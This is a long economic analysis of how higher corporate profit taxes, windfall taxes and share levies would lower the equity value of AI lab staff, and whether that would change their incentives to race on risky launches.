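A better test will come after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, when employees can sell another 35%. The named signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are worth following because they expressed concern about the pace of AI before the listing. If they then leave more often than colleagues who joined at the same time and did similar work, some of them may have been staying for the money.

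Where departing staff go will also matter. Someone who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI has probably not rejected racing, and may receive new equity to replace what they lost. If someone gives up $10 million of unvested shares to work for a university or a regulator, the sum indicates how serious their concern is.

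## How a tax on profits would lower the value of staff shares

A tax on corporate profits could cost many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI millions of dollars, even though the companies would pay it, because investors who expect the tax should pay less for the companies' shares today. Economists call this fall in price "capitalisation".

### The basic calculation

A share gives its owner a part of all the profit the company will make after tax. Investors count later profits for less because they have to wait for them. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 of profit next year is worth $100 today. If P is a share's part of all future profits before tax, discounted in this way, and t is the tax rate, the share is worth

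(1 − t) × P

Suppose Congress raises the rate from t0 to t1 and nothing else changes. P is the same before and after, so it cancels out, and the new price is the old price multiplied by

(1 − t1) / (1 − t0)

The federal tax rate on corporate profits in the United States is 21%, so shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit. If Congress raised the rate to 50%, they would keep 50 cents. The share price would fall to 0.50/0.79, or about 63%, of its current level, and the average Anthropic holding of $44 million would fall to about $28 million. The rate rises by only 29 percentage points, but the price falls by 37% because shareholders lose 29 of the 79 cents they now keep.

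The 50% rate is only an example, but the US corporate tax rate was 52% for most of the 1950s. A return to 35%, the rate until 2017, would reduce the value of the same holding to about $36 million.

This calculation assumes that profits before tax stay the same. A lab that responded by charging its customers more or paying its staff less would pass on part of the tax, so its shares would fall less.

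It also treats a company's whole value as future profit, but Anthropic holds cash that a profit tax would not reduce. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash before its listing at $131 billion, and the listing raised about $92 billion more. If about $220 billion of a $1.5 trillion valuation is cash, the factor of 0.63 applies only to the remaining 85%, and the $44 million holding falls to about $30 million.

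### Losses, deductions and profits earned abroad

American companies can carry losses forward and deduct them from later profits. A $10 billion loss eventually saves a company $2.1 billion in tax at a 21% rate and $5 billion at 50%, so old losses become more valuable when the rate rises. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2018), in *Company stock price reactions to the 2016 election shock*, found the reverse effect after Donald Trump unexpectedly won the presidency. Investors began to expect lower corporate taxes, and shares in companies with large unused losses did worse than other shares.

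This protection is probably small for AI labs, because their valuations are much larger than their losses. If a lab's future profits were worth $1 trillion before tax and it could soon deduct $50 billion of past losses, a 50% tax rate would lower the lab's value by 34%, compared with 37% without them.

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic is still losing money. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. But Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its accounts for that period show a loss of about $80 billion, mostly because some of its notes became more valuable as the stock rose. Anthropic probably can't deduct that kind of loss from its taxable profits. But taxable profit also differs from cash flow, so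 Anthropic could have taken in more cash than it spent and still owed no income tax.

Labs can also deduct much of their spending on chips and research immediately. This delays their tax bills but gives their share prices only limited protection from a higher tax rate. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion on chips this year and earns $150 billion from them next year. Ignoring interest, it makes $50 billion before tax. Shareholders keep $39.5 billion of that at a 21% rate and $25 billion at 50%, so the higher rate still multiplies what they keep by a factor of 0.63. At 50%, the government in effect pays half the cost of the chips and takes half the revenue.

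The result is much worse if the rate rises between the spending and the revenue. The lab saves $21 billion in tax by deducting the chips at 21%, then pays $75 billion on the revenue at 50%. It loses $4 billion on a project that would have made $39.5 billion if the rate had stayed at 21%. A surprise tax would be hardest on a lab that had just finished buying a lot of equipment. Anthropic could deduct much of its spending at the new rate because most of it is still to come, with about $800 billion of computing commitments by Mowshowitz's count.

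Deductions and other tax breaks have let some large technology companies pay very little tax. Ramzanali cites estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that put effective federal tax rates at 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. If a lab expected to pay 4% forever, and a rise in the official rate from 21% to 50% increased this in proportion, to 9.5%, its shares would lose only 6% of their value. But a company that deducts equipment early has less to deduct later, so rates this low may not last.

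A lab's foreign profits might also escape an American tax. If 40% of its profits escaped the tax, the $44 million holding would fall to about $34 million. Congress could apply the higher rate to foreign profits too, and since 2017 it has charged a minimum tax on some of them. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes an international solution.

### Taxes that investors only expect

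A lab that pays no tax today can still lose value when investors expect it to pay more later. Suppose a lab will make no profit for five years and then $100 billion a year before tax, and investors discount at 10% a year. At a 21% tax rate, the lab is worth about $490 billion today. If investors learn that the rate will be 50% by the time the profits begin, its value falls by about $180 billion, to $310 billion, six years before its first tax payment.

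If Congress were certain to repeal the tax within five years, this lab would never pay it and its share price should not fall. Young companies get most of their value from distant profits, so their staff would lose much more from a permanent tax than from a temporary one. If a lab got a quarter of its value from the years before repeal, a temporary 50% rate would lower its share price by about 9%.

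Investors usually can't be sure that a tax will pass. In their study of the 2016 election, Wagner and colleagues explain how this affects the price. When the outcome becomes known, the price should change by

(price with the tax − price without it) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that investors had already given to the tax. For the average Anthropic holding, the difference between the two prices is about $16 million. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of a 50% tax, the holding would already have lost $1.6 million. It would lose another $14.5 million when the tax became certain.

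Employees who sell before investors expect the tax avoid the fall in share value. If an Anthropic engineer with $44 million of vested shares sold 10% of them at the listing price, as the lock-up allowed, the engineer would keep that $4.4 million whatever Congress did, and the buyer would bear any later loss on those shares. The engineer's remaining $39.6 million of shares would fall to about $25 million once investors expected the tax.

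OpenAI itself bought the shares that its staff sold in August 2026. If investors now came to expect a higher tax, the colleagues and investors who kept their shares would bear the loss that the sellers avoided.

New recruits would mostly escape the loss too, because a lab that promises someone $2 million of stock has to provide more shares when each share is worth less. The loss would fall on people who already hold shares when expectations change.

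### Flat taxes, windfall taxes and levies paid in shares

A flat tax takes the same percentage of all profit, while a windfall tax applies only to profit above a threshold. The government can also take shares in a company instead of cash, and then receive part of all the company's later profits as an owner.

The table shows how much of a lab's yearly profit would be left for its existing shareholders under each design. The windfall tax in this example is 21% on the first $50 billion of profit and 50% on the rest. The share levy gives the government half the company and keeps the ordinary 21% tax.

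| Yearly profit before tax | 21% tax, as now | Flat 50% tax | 50% tax above $50 billion | Government owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $23.7 billion | $15 billion | $23.7 billion | $11.9 billion |
| $100 billion | $79 billion | $50 billion | $64.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| $400 billion | $316 billion | $200 billion | $214.5 billion | $158 billion |

The windfall tax costs shareholders nothing if the lab makes $30 billion a year, but nearly a third of their profit if it makes $400 billion. Like the old cap on OpenAI's PPUs, it mainly reduces the reward for very large profits, though it takes only part of the gain above the limit. If investors already expect a lab to become enormously profitable, its staff would lose almost as much from this tax as from the flat one.

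A tax on profits affects shareholders in much the same way as a levy on shares. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) recounts the economist Dean Baker's argument that a 21% profit tax already resembles a 21% government stake, because the government takes 21% of the profits and shares the losses by letting companies deduct them later. By this reasoning, a government that took half the shares and kept the 21% tax would have a claim on 60.5% of the profits. Raising the tax from 21% to 50% would cost shareholders about as much as a levy of 37% of the shares.

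The share levy has the most detailed proposal. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. The companies would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and a public fund would hold the stock. Sanders built on *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz call for companies to pay in newly issued shares. They acknowledge that shareholders would bear most of the cost through dilution.

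If Anthropic gave the fund as many new shares as already exist, each $83 share would be worth about $41.50 and the $44 million holding would fall to $22 million. Options would lose slightly more than half their value, because staff would still have to pay an average of $2.91 to exercise each one.

The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, leaves some doubt about the size of the dilution. It sets the tax at "50% of all outstanding equity interests", which could mean that a company issues new shares equal to half of those outstanding. The fund would then own only a third of the company, and the $44 million holding would fall to about $29 million. But in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promises the public 50% ownership, so he almost certainly intends the larger dilution.

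A share levy would be harder for staff to escape than a profit tax. It would dilute their holdings even if their lab never made a taxable profit, and deductions and foreign earnings would not reduce it. They would also lose half their claim on the company's cash. If a later Congress repealed the levy, it might not return the shares. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, a partnership would have to hand over part of its capital or profits, so a lab could not avoid the levy by changing its legal form.

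The share price could fall by more than half if investors feared how the fund would use its votes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the commission running the fund could try to block a profitable release it considered dangerous.

The fund might also need cash from the companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends to pay out 5% of its value each year. For the fund to receive 5% on its stake at the listing valuation, Anthropic would need to pay about $75 billion a year in dividends. Anthropic generated $3.9 billion of cash in half a year. Staff would receive dividends too, but the company would have much less to spend on computers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz instead expect the fund to sell shares regularly, which could lower the price for employees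 selling at the same time.

Avi-Yonah points out that a levy repeated every year could eventually leave private shareholders with nothing. If the government took 10% of the company each year, an employee who received no new shares would keep only 35% of their original stake after ten years.

### Other proposals and their chances

Several other proposals would tax AI companies without taking half their shares. Ramzanali's options include windfall taxes, higher corporate tax rates, and taxes on data centres and AI revenue. Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" originally left the choice of tax open, though the Tax Foundation notes that it suggested taxing the industry's profits or revenues. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), Kelly introduced legislation in September that would draw on technology companies' profits to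 address job losses.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. A lab would owe this tax even in a year when it lost money. Investors who expected the tax would lower their estimate of P, the lab's profits before corporate tax, so the tax could reduce the value of staff shares even if the corporate tax rate stayed the same.

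AI executives have accepted parts of the idea. According to Roll Call, Amodei suggested in June that governments could fund a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Staff would pay a capital gains tax themselves when they sold their shares, whatever happened to the price. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Trump has discussed giving the public stakes in AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Trump and Altman favoured a voluntary arrangement. If a company issued new shares and gave them away, and these made up 5% of the new total, its staff's stakes would shrink by 5%, as they would under a compulsory levy.

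Roll Call wrote in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Investors could therefore have taken the bill seriously without lowering their price much. If they gave it a 2% chance of passing and expected the tax to halve the share price, the average Anthropic holding would lose $440,000 in value.

### Whether OpenAI paid corporate tax before October 2025

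OpenAI's capped-profit company did not itself pay federal corporate income tax. The OpenAI nonprofit's return for 2021, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), lists OpenAI LP, the original capped-profit company, as a partnership for tax purposes. A partnership usually pays no federal income tax, and its partners instead report their portions of the profit and pay any tax they owe.

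OpenAI later reorganised the business under OpenAI Global, LLC. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists both this company and Aestas, LLC, the company behind staff's PPUs, as partnerships. The nonprofit called the equity that some of its officers and directors held a "profits interest" and valued it at $0 when granted, under standard tax rules. This supports the idea that the $0 value that worried former employees in 2024 was only a tax convention.

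But OpenAI's structure also included ordinary corporations, which owe tax on any profit they make. The important one for staff was OAI Corporation, which became a corporation in September 2023, according to KidzSearch's *OpenAI corporate structure*, a wiki page that quotes court filings. It stood between OpenAI Global and a holding company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says the holding company combined the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors. In a California filing, OpenAI (2026) named OAI Corporation and Microsoft in connection with OpenAI Global, which fits this account.

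Staff's part of any profits would therefore have gone through OAI Corporation, which would have had to pay the 21% tax first. OpenAI probably added the corporation to protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. In its return for 2023, OpenAI said it had structured itself so that its for-profit companies' activities would not flow through to the nonprofit.

A higher corporate tax would therefore have had little direct effect on PPUs before September 2023. After that it could have lowered their value, even though OpenAI was losing billions of dollars and probably owed little or no federal corporate tax. Since October 2025, OpenAI's staff have owned stock in a public benefit corporation, which pays corporate tax like any other company, so the basic calculation now applies to them as directly as it does to Anthropic's staff.

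### What happened to share prices in 2017

Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017. It had not made a major change to the tax since 1986, so most earlier research on taxes and share prices dealt with dividends. *Unequal Rewards to Firms* (Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler, 2018) studied how share prices moved between 2 November, when the bill appeared in the House of Representatives, and 22 December, when Trump signed it.

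A cut in the tax rate should help companies that pay a lot of tax more than those that pay little. Wagner and colleagues therefore compared about 1,460 listed American companies by the percentage of profits they had recently paid in tax. They measured how far each share price moved beyond what its usual relationship with the market would predict, and adjusted for the company's industry, size, growth and profitability.

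A company's shares gained an additional 0.039% for each extra percentage point of tax it had been paying. Shares in a company that had paid 30% therefore gained about 0.8 percentage points more than shares in one that had paid 10%, though the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.5 points. Most of the effect came on two days, the day the House bill appeared and the first trading day after the Senate passed its version, which makes it more likely that tax news was the cause.

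The basic calculation predicts a much larger effect than Wagner and colleagues measured. If each company's tax bill had fallen in proportion to the official rate, the company paying 30% should have gained about 17% in value, and the one paying 10% about 4%. That gap of nearly 13 percentage points is about 16 times the one they found.

Three things explain much of this difference. Investors had expected a tax cut for a year, so some of the gain came before November. A company's tax rate in one year is a poor guide to later years. In their study of the election, Wagner and colleagues found that a one-point difference in tax rates predicted a difference of only about 0.3 points a year later. Comparing companies also leaves out any gain they all shared.

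Wagner and colleagues looked for that shared gain by examining 287 trading days after the election. The whole market tended to rise on days when high-tax companies did better than low-tax ones. This suggests that hopes of a tax cut raised share prices generally, but good economic news could also have helped both the market and high-tax companies.

Other parts of the law mattered more for some companies. Shares in a company with half its revenue abroad did about three percentage points worse than shares in a purely American one, apparently because Congress kept raising a one-time tax on past foreign profits as the bill advanced. More generous deductions for equipment made little difference to which shares rose most. Both results suggest that staff at an AI lab would need to look at more than a tax bill's headline rate.

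Share prices also moved with the chances of a tax cut before Congress passed one. In May 2017, after Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey, talk of impeachment made a tax cut look less likely, and shares in high-tax companies did much worse than shares in low-tax ones. This supports the claim that staff could lose money when investors expect a tax, even before it becomes law.

The evidence is harder to apply to the labs because the 2017 comparison excluded companies without a pre-tax profit. The companies with unused losses in the election study are a closer match, but probably few of them resembled a lab whose investors expect enormous profits in the 2030s. The research is good evidence that expected corporate taxes affect share prices, but it doesn't confirm that a 50% rate would lower Anthropic's price by 37%.

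### Why private valuations may respond more slowly

Even stock market investors can take a long time to work out what a new tax means. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler, in *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, found that the 2017 law cut the median company's effective tax rate from 31.7% to 20.8% but raised the rate for 15% of companies. Share prices did not fully reflect the law's effects until the following year, after companies had published their accounts.

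Anthropic's staff would probably see part of a new tax's effect within days, because investors trade its shares constantly, but OpenAI's staff might see no effect for months. When OpenAI bought shares from its staff in August 2026, it used the valuation from March. If Congress had made a permanent 50% tax certain in May, shares worth $10 million in March would have been worth about $6.3 million by the basic calculation, but OpenAI could still have paid $10 million for them.

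An outside buyer would have had more reason to insist on a lower price. But private companies usually try to avoid selling shares for less than in the previous round, because a lower price can worry staff and customers. Existing investors may also prefer to delay admitting that their stakes have lost value. A lab with plenty of cash can postpone its next round and hope that its growth makes up for the tax. By the time OpenAI set a new price, that price would also reflect months of other news, so an engineer might be unable to tell how much of the change came from the tax.

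## Whether a lower share value would change what staff do

A tax that cut the average Anthropic holding from $44 million to about $28 million would still leave the owner rich. It would change the owner's view of a risky launch only if it reduced the gain from speed enough that they thought the danger outweighed it.

Let D be what an employee would gain from the faster course if there were no profit tax, and let c again be the dollar value the employee places on the added risk. At a tax rate of t, the employee favours speed if

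(1 − t)D > c

Suppose an engineer would gain $5 million (D) from speed, and must keep more than $3 million (c) of it to prefer speed to waiting. At today's 21% rate, the engineer keeps $3.95 million and favours speed. At 50%, the engineer keeps $2.5 million and would rather wait. The preference changes once the rate passes 40%, because the engineer then keeps less than $3 million.

Raising the rate from 21% to 50% would change the minds of people whose c is between 50% and 79% of their D. An engineer with the same D who would accept the risk for $1 million would still favour speed, and one who would want $4.5 million would already oppose it at 21%. Nobody knows how many lab staff are in the 50% to 79% range.

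Anyone whose c is zero or negative would favour speed at any tax rate below 100%. This includes staff who see no added danger and staff who think the world is safer if their lab stays ahead. The second belief is common enough among AI developers that a tax could fail to sway many of the strongest supporters of speed.

A tax could also encourage people who already oppose a launch to say so. An engineer might gain $2.9 million from a launch at the current tax rate but consider its risk as bad as losing $5 million. Stopping the launch would then be worth $2.1 million to the engineer, and an objection with a one in 1,000 chance of success would be worth $2,100. A 50% tax rate would cut the engineer's gain from the launch to about $1.8 million, which would raise the value of the objection to about $3,200.

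### Why a flat tax may change nothing

The rule assumes that c stays at $3 million when the engineer becomes poorer, which is doubtful. Someone with $30 million might require at least $3 million to accept a risk, but would probably accept it for much less if they had only $300,000. A tax makes staff poorer, so it may lower c as well as the gain from speed.

Economists often assume "logarithmic utility", which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to a person however rich they are. Suppose nearly all the engineer's wealth is in the company. Let F be the value of the holding before profit tax if the lab goes fast, and S its value if the lab goes slowly. The engineer's extra satisfaction from going fast is

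ln((1 − t)F) − ln((1 − t)S)
= ln F − ln S

where ln is the natural logarithm. The tax rate cancels out, because a flat tax takes the same percentage of both outcomes.

If F is $45 million and S is $40 million, going fast makes the engineer 12.5% richer at any tax rate. After tax, the choice is between $35.6 million and $31.6 million at a 21% rate, and between $22.5 million and $20 million at 50%. The higher rate cuts the gain from speed from $3.95 million to $2.5 million. But an engineer who wanted $3 million to accept the risk at the lower rate would want only about $1.9 million at the higher one, and so would still favour speed.

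This is the strongest objection to using a flat profit tax against racing, though it depends on how people value money. The tax would make the engineer keener on speed if the value of an extra dollar falls faster with wealth than logarithmic utility implies, because the engineer would need the money more. It would make the engineer less keen if that value falls more slowly.

Staff who plan to give most of their money away may belong to this last group. A large charity can use a donor's thirtieth million almost as well as the first, so c would barely change as the donor's holding shrank. A 50% tax would then reduce the donor's financial motive for speed by nearly 37%. A flat tax might therefore have the most effect on people with the least selfish reasons for wanting a high share price.

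### Cash from earlier sales

A profit tax does not reduce the cash that staff have already received for their shares. If the engineer also has cash of K, the extra satisfaction from going fast becomes

ln(K + (1 − t)F) − ln(K + (1 − t)S)

and the tax rate no longer cancels out. The table shows how much richer speed makes the engineer, using the same values of F and S.

| Cash from earlier sales | At a 21% tax | At a 50% tax |
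|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| $10 million | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| $20 million | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| $100 million | 3.0% | 2.1% |

For an engineer with $20 million in cash, the higher tax makes speed nearly a fifth less attractive. The cash itself has a larger effect, lowering the engineer's gain from 12.5% to 7.7% even at the current tax rate.

Staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson. More than $9 billion of this went to OpenAI's staff, so Anthropic's staff had received less than $5 billion, and they held equity worth $232 billion at the listing price. Most Anthropic staff were therefore close to the top row of the table when the company listed, and a flat tax would have barely changed their preferences. It would have more effect on those who sell a lot of shares as the lock-up ends, but they would also have less at stake in the company by then.

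### Whether a tax makes people gamble

The calculations so far treat the result of going fast as certain, but a launch can fail. A flat tax shrinks a shareholder's possible loss as well as the possible gain, which can make a cautious person more willing to take risks. Economists call this the Domar-Musgrave effect, after a 1944 paper. *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* (2023) applies it to people who divide their wealth between safe bonds and a risky business. They may invest more in the business when the government taxes its returns.

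*The economics of managerial taxes and corporate risk-taking* (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a manager choosing between two projects. The safe one pays the manager $4 or $5 and the risky one pays $3.25 or $7.75, with equal chances in each case. The manager scores each project as its average payoff minus 0.3 times its variance, a measure of how far the payoffs spread. Without tax, the safe project scores 4.43 and the risky one 3.98. A 40% tax multiplies the average by 0.6 but the variance by 0.36, so the risky project then scores higher, at 2.75 compared with 2.67.

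This manager does not become more risk-averse as the tax makes them poorer. A tax would not make an engineer with logarithmic utility and no other wealth more willing to gamble.

Real executives behaved somewhat like the manager in the example. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies spent more on research and development when their senior managers faced higher personal income tax rates. The rate for middle-income earners made no difference, so the executives' own taxes are more likely to be the cause. But research spending is a poor measure of racing, since a lab could race by cutting safety research. The study also concerns taxes on executives' incomes, so it is a reason for caution about a profit tax, not a prediction of its effects.

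### Taking most of the largest gains

A windfall tax avoids the logarithmic objection because it takes a larger percentage of the lab's profit if the lab goes fast than if it goes slowly. Suppose the government takes 21% of the profit the lab would make by going slowly and 80% of anything above that. The engineer's holding is still worth $31.6 million if the lab goes slowly, but going fast adds only $1 million (3.2%) instead of $3.95 million (12.5%).

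The tax's effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold. If a fast lab's profits never reached it, the tax would change nothing. If the threshold were half the profit from going slowly, speed would still make the engineer only about 5% richer, but the tax would cost the engineer $11.8 million even if the lab went slowly. Congress also cannot know what a lab would have earned at a different pace, and the same high rate would apply to extra profit from a safer or more useful product.

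The closest evidence comes from *Sharing Risk with the Government*, which examines 113 changes in American states' corporate tax rates. A state takes a share of a company's gains but often bears a smaller share of its losses, so a higher rate reduces the expected profit from risky projects more than from safe ones. The average company took less risk after a tax rise, partly by making its research less risky, but did not take more after a cut. Rules that let companies use losses to reduce their taxes weakened the response, so a lab with large deductible losses might respond less.

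*Do Corporate Taxes Hinder Innovation* also links higher state taxes to less patenting, less research spending and fewer new products. It compares neighbouring counties across state borders, where local economic conditions should be similar. The findings suggest that a profit tax could slow a lab, but perhaps because the company could justify fewer chips and researchers, not because its staff wanted anything different. The company might also cut safety research for the same reason.

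### How employers would respond

AI labs usually set new grants in dollars, so a known tax would barely affect the stakes of new recruits. At $83 a share, a $2 million grant of Anthropic stock is about 24,100 shares. If a 50% tax had already lowered the price to about $52.50, the grant would be about 38,100 shares, and the recruit would own 1.58 times as much of the company. Each dollar of pre-tax profit would be worth 0.63 times as much to shareholders. These two changes cancel out, so the recruit would gain as much from a successful launch as if Congress had never raised the tax.

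Existing holders' stakes would shrink at first but could recover. An OpenAI employee with $4 million of stock would lose about $1.5 million, roughly what the company granted its average employee in 2025. One more year's grant would bring the holding back to $4 million. Early employees with $100 million would take far longer to recover from the tax.

Grants set at a fixed dollar value also weaken incentives in normal times. *The Pay to Performance Incentives of Executive Stock Options* (Hall, 1998) finds that they give weaker incentives than granting a fixed number of options each year, because an executive who raises the share price receives fewer options in the next grant. If a tax lowered the share price, staff on fixed-value grants would receive more shares the next time, which would soften the tax's effect.

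Companies may also compensate people for losses on old grants. Hall and Knox (2004), in *Underwater Options and the Dynamics of Executive Pay‐to‐Performance Sensitivities*, found that options give executives weaker incentives as the share price falls below the exercise price. This often creates pressure to lower the exercise price or otherwise restore the incentives. Anthropic's options would still be very valuable at $52.50 a share, so the pressure to compensate its staff would come mostly from rivals' job offers.

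A tax deduction would reduce the company's cost of such compensation. American companies can usually deduct stock pay from taxable profits, though the law limits this for top executives of listed companies. If the lab has enough taxable profit, an extra $1 million of deductible stock costs shareholders $790,000 at a 21% tax rate and $500,000 at 50%. Making up the whole loss for Anthropic's staff would take about $85 billion of stock, or roughly $43 billion after the deduction at the 50% rate. The company would more likely compensate only a few hundred researchers it could not do without.

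Employers could instead pay more in cash. According to *Taxes, Risk-Taking Incentives, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, companies moved executive pay from equity to cash after state corporate taxes rose, but did not change it after tax cuts. If labs made the same shift for ordinary staff, new recruits would have smaller stakes and the tax would have a lasting effect on their incentives. But labs that need cash for computers may be reluctant. The same paper links corporate tax rises to more "systematic" risk, the kind that moves with the whole market. This seems to conflict with the finding that companies became more cautious, although the two studies measured risk differently.

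Foreign rivals might pay no American tax on most of their profits. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of unvested equity in an American lab, and a foreign lab offers $8 million of its own stock. Before the tax, accepting would cost the researcher $2 million. After the tax, the unvested equity would be worth about $6.3 million, so the researcher would gain $1.7 million by moving. The American lab would have to issue more shares to keep the researcher, who would otherwise develop AI for the foreign lab. If the researcher left, colleagues might also worry more about the foreign lab and become more convinced that their own had to move quickly. Rival American labs would not gain this advantage, since the tax would lower their share prices too.

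### Whose pay rose after the 2017 tax cut

A profit tax can also affect staff pay, because companies share some of their profits with employees. In *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers’ Earnings*, Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026) used federal tax records from 2013 to 2019 to study how a tax cut affected pay. They compared companies that pay corporate tax with "S corporations", whose owners pay the tax on profits personally and received a smaller cut. Pay had followed similar trends in the two groups before the law changed, so the tax cut probably caused much of the later difference.

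Kennedy and colleagues found no detectable pay gain for workers below the 90th percentile of pay within their company. Pay rose by an extra 1.2% at the 95th percentile and 2.3% at the 99th. The five highest-paid people in each company gained 2.6%, or about $9,700 each on average.

Pay at the 95th percentile rose by 2% among people who had stayed at the same company throughout the period, but did not detectably change among new hires. Kennedy and colleagues think companies were probably sharing their extra profits with well-placed employees rather than paying for higher productivity, which should have raised new hires' pay too. Executives' raises also had little to do with their companies' performance.

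If a tax rise has the opposite effect of a tax cut, experienced AI researchers would lose some pay as well as share value, while new recruits would lose little of either. Kennedy and colleagues' estimates imply that raising the rate from 21% to 50% would lower pay by about 10% at the 95th percentile and 19% for the top five earners. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The 2017 law let one group of companies keep about 5.5% more of each extra dollar of profit than the other group, while this rise would reduce what companies keep by 37%. The main sample also excludes listed companies and those with more than $10 billion in annual sales, and the results cover only the first two years after the 2017 tax cut. Employers may also find it harder to reduce pay than to raise it.

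Lower salaries would probably do little to discourage racing. A salary does not rise automatically when a launch succeeds, so cutting it would not change how much staff gain from moving faster. Staff would give up less money by resigning, though, which could help someone who wants to leave over safety.

### Tools that act on staff directly

Congress or the labs could change employees' incentives without going through the company's profits.

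| Tool | Effect on the gain from speed | Effect on leaving or speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital gains tax | Takes the same percentage of fast and slow gains | Discourages selling, so staff have less cash to fall back on |
| Longer vesting | Makes later accidents cost staff more | Makes leaving more expensive |
| Capped upside | Removes gains above the cap | Little |
| Pay tied to safety | Adds a cost to careless speed | Depends on who judges safety |
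| Protected equity for leavers | None | Removes the threat to vested equity |

A higher capital gains tax has the same weakness as a flat profit tax under logarithmic utility. It would also miss much of what recent recruits receive, because the United States taxes RSUs as wages when employees get the shares and applies capital gains tax only to later growth. Founders and early shareholders would pay the most.

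Employers might also raise pay to offset taxes on their staff. Bennett, Coles and Wang (2025), in *How Executive Compensation Changes In Response To Personal Income Tax Shocks*, found that chief executives' pay rose by 6.4% to 7.4% two years after a large rise in state income tax, enough to cover most of the extra tax. The response was stronger for executives with more job opportunities elsewhere, which leading AI researchers also have. Drexel LeBow's 2022 summary of an earlier draft, published under the same title, reports that the extra pay came in both cash and stock. Extra stock would partly restore the stake that the tax was meant to reduce.

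*Does Tax Policy Affect Executive Compensation* (Frydman and Molloy, 2009), an older study of top executives at large companies from 1946 to 2005, found instead that several kinds of pay responded little to tax changes. An executive can escape a state tax by moving to another state, but a federal tax is much harder to escape, so staff would probably have less success in making their employers pay for it.

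The evidence on vesting is stronger, though it too concerns chief executives. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner (2019) studied hundreds of companies that removed vesting periods from existing options to avoid a charge under a new accounting rule. The date the rule took effect for each company depended on when its financial year ended, which had little to do with its prospects. After the vesting periods were removed, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more equity. Edmans and colleagues similarly found that companies cut investment when their chief executives' equity vests.

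Longer vesting could therefore make staff care more about what happens after a launch, but it would also give worried employees more to lose by resigning. A holding period would avoid this problem. Staff would own their shares from the start and keep them if they left, but could not sell them for several years. An engineer with $10 million of such shares would lose money if an accident happened two years after a launch, but could still resign over the launch without forfeiting them. However, staff would wait longer for the cash that makes them financially independent of the company.

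A cap on staff gains also avoids the logarithmic objection, at least for people who have reached the cap. OpenAI's old cap provides almost no evidence of how people respond, because few employees had reached it by November 2023 and the company abolished it two years later. If one lab brought back a cap and its rivals did not, it would struggle to recruit.

Pay tied to safety could overcome the free-rider problem. Suppose a quarter of an engineer's $2 million yearly grant depends on outside evaluators finding no serious failure in the models their team releases. If skipping some tests raises the chance of a failure by 20 percentage points, skipping them would cost the engineer $100,000 on average. An engineer with an average Anthropic holding would gain less than that from a launch that added $3 billion to the company's value.

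*The Effect of Taxes on CEO Performance* (Arnemann, Buhlmann and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that such rewards matter. It studied listed American companies from 1992 to 2017 and found that when state taxes took more of chief executives' pay, the executives met fewer of the goals on which that pay depended and took on more work for other companies' boards. Executives therefore seem to work harder for a target when they keep more of the reward, so a higher income tax could weaken the effect of a safety bonus. But the study did not test safety goals, and a bonus for having no failures might encourage staff to hide them. Having outsiders look for failures would reduce this risk but not remove it.

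Protecting former employees' equity would reduce the financial risk of criticizing the company much more than a profit tax would. For a former employee with a 5% chance of losing $1.7 million of vested equity by speaking out, a 50% profit tax would lower the expected cost from $85,000 to about $54,000. Someone who valued the freedom to speak at $20,000 would still stay silent. An enforceable ban on cancelling vested equity would bring the cost close to zero, but Call and colleagues did not test whether such a ban leads more people to speak out.

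A ban on cancelling vested equity would not protect an employee who resigned with $10 million still unvested. A lab could let people who resign over a serious safety concern keep vesting for another year, which would give this employee $2.5 million if the equity vested evenly over four years. But someone would have to decide which concerns were genuine, and a company that made the decision itself could reject claims from its sharpest critics.
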